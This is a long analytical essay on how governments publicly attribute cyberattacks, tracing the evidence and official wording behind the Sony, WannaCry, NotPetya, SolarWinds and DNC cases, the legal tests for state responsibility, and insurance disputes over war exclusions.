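In September 2018 American prosecutors unsealed a complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced that he was charged with conspiracy over the Sony attack, the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and WannaCry. FBI agent Nathan Shields set out the evidence in a 172-page affidavit. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants to obtain records of roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and had sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries.

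Shields connected Park to the Sony attack through a chain of accounts:

1. In September 2014 a Facebook user called "Andoson David" posted links on the pages of two actors in *The Interview*, promising nude photos of celebrities. The links led to malware.
2. Whoever created that Facebook account had registered it with a Gmail account, tty198410. Somebody used the same device to open tty198410 and two more Gmail accounts, watsonhenny and yardgen.
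3. The user of watsonhenny signed up for one of Sony's file-sharing services on 22 September. The user of yardgen sent tty198410 a practice phishing email, addressed to one of the film's actors.
4. The owner of tty198410 stored a password-protected file online and shared it with just one other account, ttykim1018.
5. That last account was one of several that Park and his colleagues used for ordinary programming work at a company called Chosun Expo. Park used his real name in them.

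Investigators also found Park's résumé, with his photograph, in an email from January 2011. He had worked for Chosun Expo in Dalian, China, and had apparently returned to North Korea before the attack on Sony.

The same accounts, along with the malware, connected the Sony attack to the other operations.

| What they had in common | Sony Pictures | Bangladesh Bank | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watsonhenny account | Signed up for a Sony service | Held the addresses of 37 bank employees | No link given |
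| The yardgen account | Sent the practice email addressed to an actor | Sent fake job applications to bank staff | No link given |
| A table of 75 encryption codes | In three pieces of malware from Sony's network | In malware from a related break-in at a Philippine bank | In an early version |
| A hijacked computer in Saudi Arabia | Contacted by some malware of a family used against Sony | Used to create an account that targeted Bangladeshi banks | Controlled malware that spread an earlier version in March and April 2017 |

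The codes in the table are numbers that identify encryption methods. When a web browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of these numbers to show which methods it can use. Some of the group's malware imitated this message to make its traffic look normal, and picked the numbers from the table. The programs found at Sony contained the table but never used it. Shields thought the programmers had included it by accident when they built several tools from one private library of code.

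He conceded that any single similarity might mean only that someone had shared or sold the code. His argument depended on the number of similarities and on the separate evidence from the accounts. The link to WannaCry is the weakest of the three. Mikanagi and Mačák note in *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a legal study of the case, that the affidavit gives no specific internet address or email account for the final WannaCry attack, so the link depends on earlier versions of the malware.

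### How the objections held up

Rogers was right that reused malware proves little by itself, but by 2018 the case no longer depended on it. The unused table is better evidence than ordinary shared code. A forger could have copied it, as somebody copied the header in Olympic Destroyer, but he would have had to plant it in 2014, before anyone had noticed it, for investigators to find its match in WannaCry in 2017. Even so, the malware shows only that one group was behind several attacks. The evidence that the group was North Korean comes mainly from the accounts and addresses.

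The theory that an outsider had used North Korean addresses also looks much weaker now. North Korea has a block of 1,024 internet addresses assigned directly to it, and the suspicious activity came from four of them in 2014 and 2015. In March 2016 the activity from each of the four moved to a new address, and the last part of the address rose by the same amount each time. That looks like a network administrator renumbering the machines of people who worked there. The users also read about North Korean television and food supplies, and some opened the Chosun Expo accounts from the same network. An outsider could have hijacked one North Korean server to attack Sony, but it's hard to see why he would have kept using it in these other ways for years.

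One of those addresses scanned a Sony web server on 22 September 2014, two months before the attack became visible. The break-in itself is less directly linked to North Korea. It probably began with a phishing email that a Sony employee received on 25 September. The sender had registered the email account with invalid address details that also appeared in the records of five other accounts created that summer. Somebody had used one of those five to set up a Facebook account that was later accessed from a North Korean IP address. Shields could not reconstruct everything the hackers did inside Sony, because they had destroyed much of the evidence.

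The evidence refuted the objection about motive. "Andoson David" was searching for information about the film and its actors from 2 September, long before any journalist connected it with a hack. On 31 August, North Korea had denounced a television drama that the British company Mammoth Screen was planning about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea. The same user began researching the company four days later, and hackers then broke into it. A former Sony employee had no obvious reason to hack Mammoth Screen or to rob a bank in Bangladesh.

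The hackers had about two months in Sony's network to collect the computer names found in the malware. An insider could still have helped, but all the evidence can be explained without one.

Schneier's complaint about secrecy still holds for what the government had published in December 2014. The FBI was very probably right about North Korea, but it had not shown this. Its three grounds are no stronger now than they were then, and a careful reader would have been justified in waiting for more evidence. Rogers and Norse went wrong when they moved from saying the FBI hadn't proved its case to saying North Korea probably wasn't responsible or, in Norse's case, definitely wasn't.

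The FBI could probably have shown more at the time. On 8 December 2014, eleven days before the FBI's statement, Shields had looked at the two actors' public Facebook pages and noted the September posts. Pointing them out would have answered the objection about motive without revealing any intercepts. It would also have warned the hackers that the FBI was watching their accounts, several of which they went on using into 2016, and the later case depended heavily on those accounts. This may have been a good reason to wait, but the FBI's choice left outsiders with little reason to believe a true accusation.

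Even with the complaint, readers have to take much of the evidence on trust. Researchers can compare the malware themselves, but the login records are with the FBI and the companies that supplied them. Shields was only trying to establish probable cause, and Park has never stood trial.

### From Park to North Korea

Mikanagi, a Japanese foreign ministry lawyer, and Mačák, an academic, asked in 2020 what the affidavit would prove under international law if everything in it were true. They thought it strongly indicated that the same people, including Park, were behind all the operations. It does not show what Park himself did to Sony. Several people shared the accounts, and Shields described Park as one member of a team.

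They were much less satisfied with the evidence about the state, and went through the ways in which Park's acts might legally count as North Korea's:

- Park could have been part of a state organ. Shields did call him a programmer "employed by the government of North Korea", but the rest of the affidavit makes his employer Chosun Expo, a "front company".
- North Korean law could have given Chosun Expo governmental powers. Mikanagi and Mačák found no direct evidence that it had.
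- The government could have instructed the hackers to carry out the attacks. No order has come to light.
- It could have directed them. Chosun Expo's staff in China sent most of their pay to the government, and a political officer watched over them. Mikanagi and Mačák thought this came closest but was not enough without evidence that the state had guided the operations.
- It could have had effective control of each operation. The evidence fell well short of that.
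- It could have adopted the attack as its own afterwards. North Korea praised the Sony hackers warmly but insisted that it had nothing to do with them.

They concluded that the public evidence did not directly satisfy any of these tests. But the circumstantial evidence is strong. Few North Koreans can use the global internet, and those with access expect the authorities to monitor them. In 2015 a man who presented himself as a North Korean diplomat was using the watsonhenny account to discuss commodity shipments. It is very hard to believe that a team could attack foreign companies from this network for years without official approval.

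But the law requires more than approval. The diplomat's emails show that a government representative shared an account with the hackers, but they don't show that he or anyone else ordered an attack. The inference seems good enough for a public attribution, which has no fixed legal threshold, but a government would need more evidence to justify countermeasures.

Mikanagi and Mačák saw two ways around the difficulty. An international court might draw conclusions from the evidence as a whole, especially if North Korea refused to cooperate. Or a victim could accuse North Korea of failing to stop attacks launched from its territory, which would require proof that it knew of the attacks but not that it controlled them. They thought WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals, came closest to causing the serious harm such a claim may need. It is also unsettled whether states have this duty in cyberspace.

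Outside investigators have been able to add little evidence. When a UN panel of experts asked China about the case, the government replied that it had found no company registered as Chosun Expo and had no information about Park.

In February 2021 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Park and two other North Koreans, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. This time prosecutors alleged that all three belonged to units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency. If so, Park was part of a state organ, and attributing the Sony attack to North Korea would not require evidence of an order as long as he was acting in his official capacity. But the prosecutors did not set out the evidence for this allegation, whereas Shields had done so for the accounts.

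## NotPetya and SolarWinds: allied agreement and graded wording

The FBI publicly gave three grounds for blaming North Korea for the Sony hack. In February 2018, at least eight governments blamed Russia for NotPetya, a much more destructive attack, but together they published less evidence than the FBI had published about Sony.

The attack began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. The malware arrived through software that companies need to file Ukrainian taxes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya*. It then spread, partly using EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency and later stolen and posted online. Infected machines displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the malware had irreversibly encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start up.

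Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million and that the security firm ESET placed 80 percent of the damage in Ukraine. Eichensehr puts the total cost at more than $10 billion.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, accused Russia four days after the attack. RFE/RL's *Ukraine Security Service Blames Russia For Recent Cyberattack* reported that the SBU argued the hackers were the same ones who had attacked Ukraine's financial system, transport and energy facilities in December 2016, and that this "testifies to the involvement of the special services of Russian Federation".

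Outsiders could check the first step. ESET had published similar findings the day before, and in October 2018 it reported code that linked the group to the malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv. The second step depended on an earlier accusation that Ukraine had not proved in public, much as the FBI's case over Sony depended on knowing who had written some older malware. Ukraine was also fighting Russian-backed forces, so foreign governments would have expected it to blame Russia whatever the evidence.

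### The statements of February 2018

Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the United States followed within hours. Eichensehr notes that the two governments had planned to speak together, although news reports described the Americans as confirming the British finding. The United States delayed its statement because of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the day before. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had joined them by the next day, and Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania also blamed Russia.

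The five English-speaking allies share a great deal of intelligence, yet they made noticeably different claims.

| Government | Whom it blamed | How it expressed its certainty | Basis it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The Russian military, and therefore the Kremlin | "Almost certainly", with high confidence | Its own cyber agency's assessment and "the broader context" |
| United States | The Russian military | As a plain fact | None |
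| Canada | "Actors in Russia", for developing the malware | "Assesses" | Its own assessment |
| Australia | "Russian state sponsored actors" | "Has judged" | Its own agencies' advice, and consultation with Washington and London |
| New Zealand | The Russian government, according to its partners | No judgment of its own | Its partners' attribution |

The British Foreign Office was the most careful about separating intelligence from politics. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible, and ministers then judged that the Kremlin was. When British officials blamed Russia in 2020 for cyberattacks on Georgia, they defined "almost certainly" as a probability of 95 percent or more.

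Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE (2018), made the narrowest claim, saying that "actors in Russia" had developed the malware. Those actors could be soldiers or criminals, and they might not be the people who released it. CSE did not explain its wording, which may reflect doubt about the rest of the British account or only caution.

The Australian Government (2018) blamed state-sponsored actors, a term that could cover contractors as well as military units. In GCSB's *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, Andrew Hampton, the head of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, said its partners had blamed Russia, and he supported them for "calling out" the attack. RNZ's *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (2018) reports that he also said the partners had "credible intelligence" and that the attack targeted Ukraine and resembled earlier Russian ones.

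None of these governments published anything that an outsider could use to test the link to Russia. In four sentences, the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and promised consequences. The British cyber agency came closest to offering evidence when it mentioned several indicators of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability", as reproduced in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). Those indicators would help rule out amateurs, but several states have hackers that capable.

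The Kremlin's spokesman called the accusations "unsubstantiated and groundless". "Unsubstantiated" was a fair description of what the allies had published. Russia also argued in its defence that the malware had hit Russian firms. This is poor evidence of innocence, because NotPetya spread by itself and could reach any company connected to an infected network. The hackers may have been careless about where it went, or may not have minded.

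### From "the Russian military" to six officers

Over the next two and a half years, the accusers became much more specific. In March 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The Treasury Department described NotPetya as an attack that the White House and the British government had attributed to the Russian military a month earlier. This description only refers back to those two attributions and is not a further one.

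In October 2018 Britain said with high confidence that the GRU was almost certainly responsible for NotPetya. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* also lists the attack as one Britain had attributed to the GRU in February, though the February statement named only "the Russian military". On the same day as the October statement, Australia named the GRU for a pattern of malicious activity.

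In July 2020 the European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks. It listed the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, also called Unit 74455, for NotPetya and for attacks on Ukraine's power grid. It also listed Chosun Expo, Park Jin Hyok's employer, over WannaCry. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, so governments that had said nothing in 2018 now supported the accusation. They also accepted some legal risk, since anyone listed can ask the EU's courts to review the basis for the listing.

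Three months later an American grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455. According to Fry and Rebo's *Summary* (2020), the indictment covered attacks from November 2015 to October 2019. Prosecutors alleged that four of the officers had written parts of NotPetya, and that two of those four had also worked on Olympic Destroyer, the malware with the forged North Korean header. The group's attacks cost just three victims almost $1 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

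The indictment added six names, a unit, and a division of labour. If the allegations are true, they establish the legal link to Russia, because a military intelligence unit is a state organ. The details also give outsiders more ways to catch a mistake. For example, a journalist might discover that one of the six had left the GRU before 2017, but couldn't check a claim about "the Russian military" in that way.

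But the indictment revealed much less about how the investigators knew. In the Sony case, an FBI agent's affidavit had set out the evidence, including a trail of email accounts that readers could follow to Park. The grand jury in the GRU case heard its evidence in secret, and the published indictment mostly alleges what each man did. It gives readers no comparable trail linking each officer to his part of NotPetya.

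New evidence probably explains only part of the change from "Russian military" to six named men, if any of it. The CIA had reportedly concluded by November 2017 that hackers from the Main Centre for Special Technologies created NotPetya, according to TechTarget's *CIA attributes NotPetya attacks to Russian spy agency*. If so, the United States knew which unit was responsible three months before it publicly blamed "the Russian military". Governments often know more than they announce, so a vague accusation doesn't necessarily mean they are uncertain, and a later, more detailed one may reflect only a decision to disclose more.

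### What agreement among governments proves

A conclusion seems much more likely to be true if eight governments reach it than if only one does, though how much more likely depends on how they reached it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider starts with even odds that Russia was responsible. A competent government that investigates will accuse Russia 80 percent of the time if Russia did it and 10 percent if it didn't. One accusation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the outsider's estimate from 50 to 89 percent.

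If three governments investigate separately and their errors are independent, the outsider can multiply their ratios. The combined ratio is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, and the estimate rises to 99.8 percent. If instead one government investigates and nine allies support whatever it decides, all ten accuse Russia whenever the first one does, even when it is wrong. The ratio for the ten statements together is therefore still 8.

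Separate investigations can also be wrong for the same reason. An intercepted conversation might be staged for eavesdroppers, and every ally that receives the transcript may believe it. If a shared source like this has a 5 percent chance of misleading everyone when Russia is innocent, the chance of unanimous accusations against an innocent Russia is at least 5 percent, however many governments take part. The chance of unanimous accusations against a guilty Russia is at most 100 percent, so the ratio of the second chance to the first is at most 1 / 0.05 = 20.

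| Who makes the accusation | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Russia did it |
|---|---|---|
| One government that investigated | 8 | 89% |
| Ten governments, nine of which repeat the first | 8 | 89% |
| Three governments with unconnected investigations | 512 | 99.8% |
| Any number that share a source which could mislead them all | At most 20 | At most 95% |

The five English-speaking allies probably made between one and four independent judgments about NotPetya. Britain, Canada and Australia all referred to assessments by their own agencies, and the CIA had reportedly made one. Their analysts could catch each other's errors of reasoning. But these countries' agencies routinely exchange intercepts, and none of the four governments said how much of its raw evidence it had collected itself. Australia was the most open about this, since it mentioned consulting the United States and Britain.

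New Zealand's statement adds very little to the case against Russia. SecurityWeek's *U.S., Canada, Australia Attribute NotPetya Attack to Russia* noted at the time that the country seemed to be relying entirely on its partners. Its support still carries some weight, because a close ally can ask awkward questions in private and could have declined to join in. Denmark may have had useful evidence of its own, since Maersk is a Danish company, but data from Maersk's network would show more about what the malware did than about who sent it.

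Rupp and Paulus found that 25 of the 164 accusations they studied involved some coordination between countries. They distinguish governments that support an ally's accusation after making their own assessment from those that support it without one. Japan and Australia at first supported accusations without their own assessment and later added their own findings, which makes their more recent statements better evidence. Many states can't make their own assessment because they lack the analysts and sources to check an ally's intelligence.

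Rupp and Paulus also point out that a government risks less retaliation by joining a group than by speaking alone. That is a good reason to join, but it is unrelated to whether the accusation is true. A government that doubts its ally's case usually stays silent, and the public sees only who signed, so the agreement may look more complete than it was.

A coordinated accusation shows that the accused state faces opposition from several governments, which may be its organisers' main aim. It would be far more useful as evidence if each government added a sentence saying whether it had made its own assessment and whether it had sources the others lacked. Disclosing this would reveal little to Russia about the sources themselves.

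### Merck, Mondelez and the war exclusion

NotPetya reached the courts in disputes between companies and their insurers. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered every risk they didn't specifically exclude. The food company Mondelez, which lost the use of 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, claimed about $100 million from Zurich. The insurers refused to pay. The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and several governments had by then blamed the Russian military for the attack.

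A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute. The appeals judges concluded from the history of such exclusions that they concerned military action. An attack on a civilian company's accounting software did not qualify, whether a government or a private hacker had launched it, so the court did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible. The trial judge had also noted that insurers knew states carried out cyberattacks but had not changed the old wording to exclude them.

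Merck and its remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Mondelez and Zurich had settled in October 2022, midway through a trial in Illinois, so the Illinois court never ruled on the exclusion.

An insurer that relies on an exclusion normally has to prove, on a balance of probabilities, that it applies. Zurich could not have called a CIA analyst to explain the classified evidence. To prove the attribution, it would have had the governments' brief statements, the private firms' research and, from October 2020, an indictment. A court might have found that evidence sufficient, but these cases produced no judicial finding that Russia was responsible or that the evidence fell short.

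Insurers then rewrote the exclusions. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members that from the end of March 2023 their standalone cyber policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a state's security or ability to function. The policies also had to make clear whether they covered computers outside the affected state, as Merck's American machines had been, and set out how the insurer and policyholder would decide which state was behind an attack.

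The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, published model clauses in November 2021. The main factor in attributing an operation was whether the government of the country where the damaged computer was located had attributed it to another state or to those acting on its behalf. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference. If the government took unreasonably long or said nothing, the insurer had to prove attribution with other available evidence. Revised clauses in 2023 gave official attributions less weight. One version treats them as evidence that the parties may consider, and another leaves attribution out.

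NotPetya shows how awkward the 2021 insurance wording could be. If a company's damaged computer was in Chicago, the relevant statement was the White House's, which was clear but took almost eight months. If the computer was in Toronto, the relevant government was Canada's, and it had blamed "actors in Russia" for developing the malware. That does not clearly attribute the attack to a state or to anyone acting for one. If the computer was in Auckland, the relevant government was New Zealand's, and it had reported what its partners thought. Officials chose different words, presumably without considering insurance, so the same malware could have led to three different arguments about coverage.

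Officials who know about such clauses have a new reason to choose their words carefully. A domestic hospital might lose its insurance payment if a minister names a foreign state, but keep it if the minister says only that the attack was "linked to" that state. Wording chosen for its effect on insurance would tell the public less about the evidence. The courts in Merck at least avoided making a company's claim depend on a government statement.

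### SolarWinds: from "likely Russian" to the SVR

In December 2020 the security firm FireEye, while investigating a breach of its own network, discovered that hackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program that the Texas company SolarWinds sells to large organisations for managing their networks. About 18,000 customers had installed the infected updates. The hackers went further into only a small share of those networks, but the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among them.

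On 18 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia was "pretty clearly" responsible. The next day President Trump wrote on Twitter that the press was afraid to discuss the possibility that "it may be China (it may!)". He gave no evidence. For more than two weeks, the United States had no agreed public position on who was responsible.

In a joint statement on 5 January 2021, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and the NSA attributed "most or all" of the recently discovered intrusions to a hacking group "likely Russian in origin", and said they believed its purpose was to gather intelligence. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. "Russian in origin" describes where the group comes from without saying that the Russian government sent it. The agencies had contradicted the president, but about as cautiously as they could.

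The wording "most or all" was a sensible precaution, because researchers had found a second piece of malware, Supernova, on some SolarWinds systems. It came from different hackers who had exploited a different flaw, and in March 2021 the security firm Secureworks linked it to a group that was probably Chinese. China may therefore have had a part in a SolarWinds intrusion, but not in the operation under dispute. Governments need to specify which intrusion they are attributing, especially when several groups have attacked the same product.

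Private firms supplied most of the public technical evidence. FireEye published a detailed description of the backdoor, and Microsoft traced what the hackers did after they got in. Both were slow to name a country. FireEye filed the hackers under a temporary label, UNC2452, because it could not yet match them to any group it knew. In February 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and that his company had found none pointing elsewhere. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought the operation looked most like Russian work. In April 2022 FireEye's successor, Mandiant, formally merged UNC2452 with APT29, a group that Western governments tie to the same Russian agency. The American government had linked the hackers to APT29 a year earlier.

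One technical clue suggested a slightly different attribution. In January 2021 Kaspersky compared the SolarWinds backdoor with Kazuar, a spying tool that other researchers had tentatively linked to Turla. The two programs used similar formulas to set how long they lay dormant and similar methods to generate an ID number for each victim. Both also relied heavily on a modified version of the same algorithm for disguising text.

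Kaspersky's researchers listed several possible explanations for the similarities. The same people might have written both programs, one team might have borrowed ideas from the other, both teams might have bought code from the same supplier, or a programmer might have changed jobs. Somebody might also have planted the similarities to shift the blame. The researchers did not choose between these explanations, which was wise given the false evidence planted in Olympic Destroyer.

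Western governments link Turla to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, but the United States eventually blamed SolarWinds on the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. If the shared code had proved that Turla was responsible, the United States would have named the right country but the wrong agency. The overlap with Kazuar was some evidence against Russia, because most of the innocent explanations for it involve Russian programmers. However, a forger could also have studied Kazuar, which researchers had described publicly in 2017.

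On 15 April 2021 the White House named the SVR as the perpetrator and said the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this. It was one of the few accusations in Rupp and Paulus's collection to state a confidence level. The same day, the government published a technical advisory on the SVR's methods, expelled ten Russian diplomats and announced new sanctions. The advisory helped companies defend themselves, but it did not show how the government had connected the hackers to the SVR.

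Between January and April, the wording changed from "likely" to "high confidence", and from "Russian in origin" to naming a particular Russian agency. Investigators had worked for three more months and may well have found better evidence, but the United States also had a new president, who was more willing to blame Russia. Neither statement explained the link to the Russian state, so an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from the new president.

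The allies' statements again varied. Britain's cyber agency thought it "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible. British analysts use that phrase for probabilities of 80 to 90 percent, one step below the "almost certainly" used for NotPetya. ODNI defines "high confidence" in cyber attribution as leaving no reasonable alternative, which sounds surer than the British wording. The two governments may have disagreed slightly about the evidence or only used different scales. Australia supported the Americans with its own assessment. The European Union expressed solidarity but left the attribution to the United States, so Rupp and Paulus count its statement as support without an independent judgment.

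### Spying and destruction

NotPetya destroyed data all over the world, while the SolarWinds hackers apparently only read and copied it. A government that accuses another state of spying often spies too, which Eichensehr thinks makes governments reluctant to complain. Hackers stole the security clearance records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, a theft that came to light in 2015, but the United States never formally blamed anyone. Its director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said only that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

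Espionage isn't clearly unlawful, either. Eichensehr's *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* quotes the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2020 that international law does not prohibit spying in itself, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory. Britain denies that there is a separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, but France holds that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may breach its sovereignty. The Netherlands, Finland and New Zealand also treat sovereignty as a rule, though it is unclear how much spying such a rule would forbid.

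An operation like SolarWinds could therefore be a wrongful act against France but lawful against Britain. On the American view, the United States could not have taken countermeasures over SolarWinds, because countermeasures require a prior wrongful act. It could only use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful measures such as expelling diplomats and imposing most economic sanctions. These measures are lawful whoever was responsible, so the United States would probably not have broken international law even if it had been wrong about the SVR.

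NotPetya is a stronger candidate for a wrongful act because it disrupted banks, airports and power companies in Ukraine, but none of the five English-speaking allies accused Russia of breaking international law in February 2018. Britain came closest when it complained of "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty", although it soon afterwards denied that sovereignty was a separate rule in cyberspace. To take countermeasures lawfully, any of the five would have had to be right that Russia was responsible.

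This suggests a lower standard of proof for accusations of spying, but weighing the harms can support a higher one. A mistaken accusation of espionage may do less harm than a mistaken accusation of sabotage, but silence about espionage usually does less harm too. Once the American agencies had published instructions for finding and removing the SolarWinds backdoor, the victims could protect themselves without knowing that the SVR was responsible. If a false accusation would then have been three times as harmful as failing to make a true one, the earlier formula implies that the government should have been more than 75 percent sure before it named Russia. "High confidence" in April would meet that threshold, but "likely" in January might not. If the hackers had instead been wiping computers, and allies had needed to know who was responsible to act together against the next attack, silence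 might have been as harmful as a false accusation. A 50 percent threshold would then have been defensible for an accusation, though not for countermeasures.

The distinction is also less firm than it looks, because an intruder who can copy files can often delete them. The SolarWinds backdoor let the hackers run any program they chose inside government networks, and the tampered tax software had given the hackers behind NotPetya much the same ability in Ukraine. When the American agencies called SolarWinds an intelligence-gathering effort, they were judging what the hackers wanted. The agencies had seen months of access without sabotage, which is decent evidence of what the hackers had done so far. To say what the hackers meant to do next, the agencies would have needed a source who knew the SVR's plans.

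## Objections to taking a government's word

Some critics, unlike the Sony skeptics, who doubted the evidence for one accusation, think people should distrust any government's accusation until they have seen proof. They have at least five arguments. The 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) is a good test of these arguments because the United States first accused Russia without publishing any evidence, then published poor evidence, and eventually published a lot of detail.

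### The DNC hack and GRIZZLY STEPPE

In September 2015 the FBI warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC) that hackers linked to the Russian government had got into at least one of its computers. According to Banks (2017), in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, neither organisation followed up with much energy, and the hackers had free access to the network for more than six months. On 22 July 2016, three days before the Democratic convention, WikiLeaks released about 20,000 stolen emails and documents. In October it began publishing the emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

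The American statement of 7 October blaming Russia contained no evidence. On 29 December, the day President Obama announced sanctions, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a thirteen-page report called GRIZZLY STEPPE, their code name for the Russian activity. They published a list of 876 suspicious internet addresses with it.

A journalist who searched his own blog's logs for those addresses found more than 80,000 visits from them. His article in The Intercept, *The U.S. Government Thinks Thousands of Russian Hackers Are Reading My Blog* (2017), explains that at least 426 of the addresses, or 49 percent, belonged at some point to the Tor network, so anybody could have used them. One of the visits was his own, made when he used Tor to download a test file whose location nobody else knew. A Vermont electricity company found that one of its laptops had contacted a listed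 address, but Russia had not broken into the power grid there.

Robert M. Lee, who runs the security firm Dragos, also objected that the report's list of names for Russian hackers mixed actual groups, such as APT28, with pieces of malware and with "Powershell Backdoor", a general type of tool. Most of the addresses and files had no dates and no link to a particular group. Readers could not tell which data came from the government and which from private firms.

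A busy Tor address is almost worthless as evidence against Russia. But the White House had presented the report as help for network administrators, not as proof. The confusion arose because so much of the report was about confirming that Russia was responsible. Lee thought the accusation was accurate and suspected that officials had removed the analysts' best material before publication. Six weeks later, the department issued CISA's *Enhanced Analysis of GRIZZLY STEPPE* (2017), which Lee thought was much better.

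*United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), the indictment returned by a District of Columbia grand jury in July 2018, was far more specific. It charged twelve GRU officers and gave their units and work addresses. It also described how the hackers invented Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker, after the DNC publicly blamed Russia on 14 June 2016. Between 4:19 and 4:56 pm Moscow time the next day, someone using a server managed by one of the GRU units searched for phrases including "think twice about" and "company's competence". At 7:02 that evening, Guccifer 2.0 published his first post, which used both phrases.

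Prosecutors also traced the hackers' payments. The hackers used one pool of bitcoin to pay for a virtual private network account, which they used to log into Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account, and for a server in Malaysia that hosted the website DCLeaks. Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker, and DCLeaks claimed to be the work of American activists. If those claims were true, the two would have had no obvious reason to share funds.

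### Confident and wrong

The first of the five arguments starts from Iraq.

1. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and expanding some of them.
2. They were badly wrong, and the public couldn't find this out beforehand because most of the evidence was secret.
3. The same agencies make cyber attributions, and they express their confidence in the same terms.

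It follows that an agency's high confidence is not enough reason to believe it.

The objection based on pre-war intelligence about Iraq has sound premises. After the invasion of March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about these weapons. Their claims about mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not interviewed themselves. Some analysts had dissented, notably at the State Department, but the summary published in 2002 barely reflected their dissent.

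Cyber attribution has an advantage over the Iraq estimate, because a hack leaves traces on the victim's own machines that private firms can examine. Several firms had blamed Russian intelligence for the DNC hack before the government did. But this evidence helps much more with the early steps of an attribution than with the last ones. Malware cannot show what a president wanted, and on that question the agencies may again be relying on one or two secret sources.

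### Who hacked the DNC, and what Moscow wanted

People still confuse several claims in the intelligence assessment of January 2017. It concluded that the GRU had stolen the emails and passed them to WikiLeaks, that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in the judgment about Trump, but the NSA had only moderate confidence.

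Most of the later argument has been about that judgment. The Republican-led House Intelligence Committee rejected it in 2018. Two years later the Senate Intelligence Committee, also led by Republicans, found specific intelligence to support it, according to Axios' *Senate Intel affirms that Russia interfered to help Trump in 2016* (2020). The Senate committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* called the assessment coherent and well constructed, and the agencies' different confidence levels justified. The analysts the committee interviewed consistently denied any political pressure to reach particular conclusions.

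Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered another review in 2025. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found the assessment "defensible" overall but found that the judgment about Trump deserved only moderate confidence. The authors had less than a week to write their draft, and most of the other agencies' analysts first saw the key intelligence at a single meeting. The judgment depended heavily on one secret report, and on a clause in it that a senior CIA officer said "five people read" in five ways. The authors also left out credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. After checking the raw intelligence, the reviewers still decided that it best supported the authors' reading of the clause.

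A month later ODNI released a 2020 report by the House committee's Republican staff. In its press release, *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), ODNI accused the Obama administration of manufacturing the assessment. According to Pentchoukov (2025), the staff report criticized the clause more harshly than the CIA's reviewers had and suggested it might be garbled. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) replied that several bipartisan investigations had reaffirmed the original finding. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Obama-era officials, the Daily Herald reported.

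The reviews also disagree about the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump that the FBI wanted to include in the assessment. The senators found that it appeared only in an annex and supported none of the judgments. The CIA's reviewers found that the main text cited the annex as the fourth point supporting the judgment about Trump. The CIA's account is more damaging because the agency's Russia specialists had objected to using the dossier at all.

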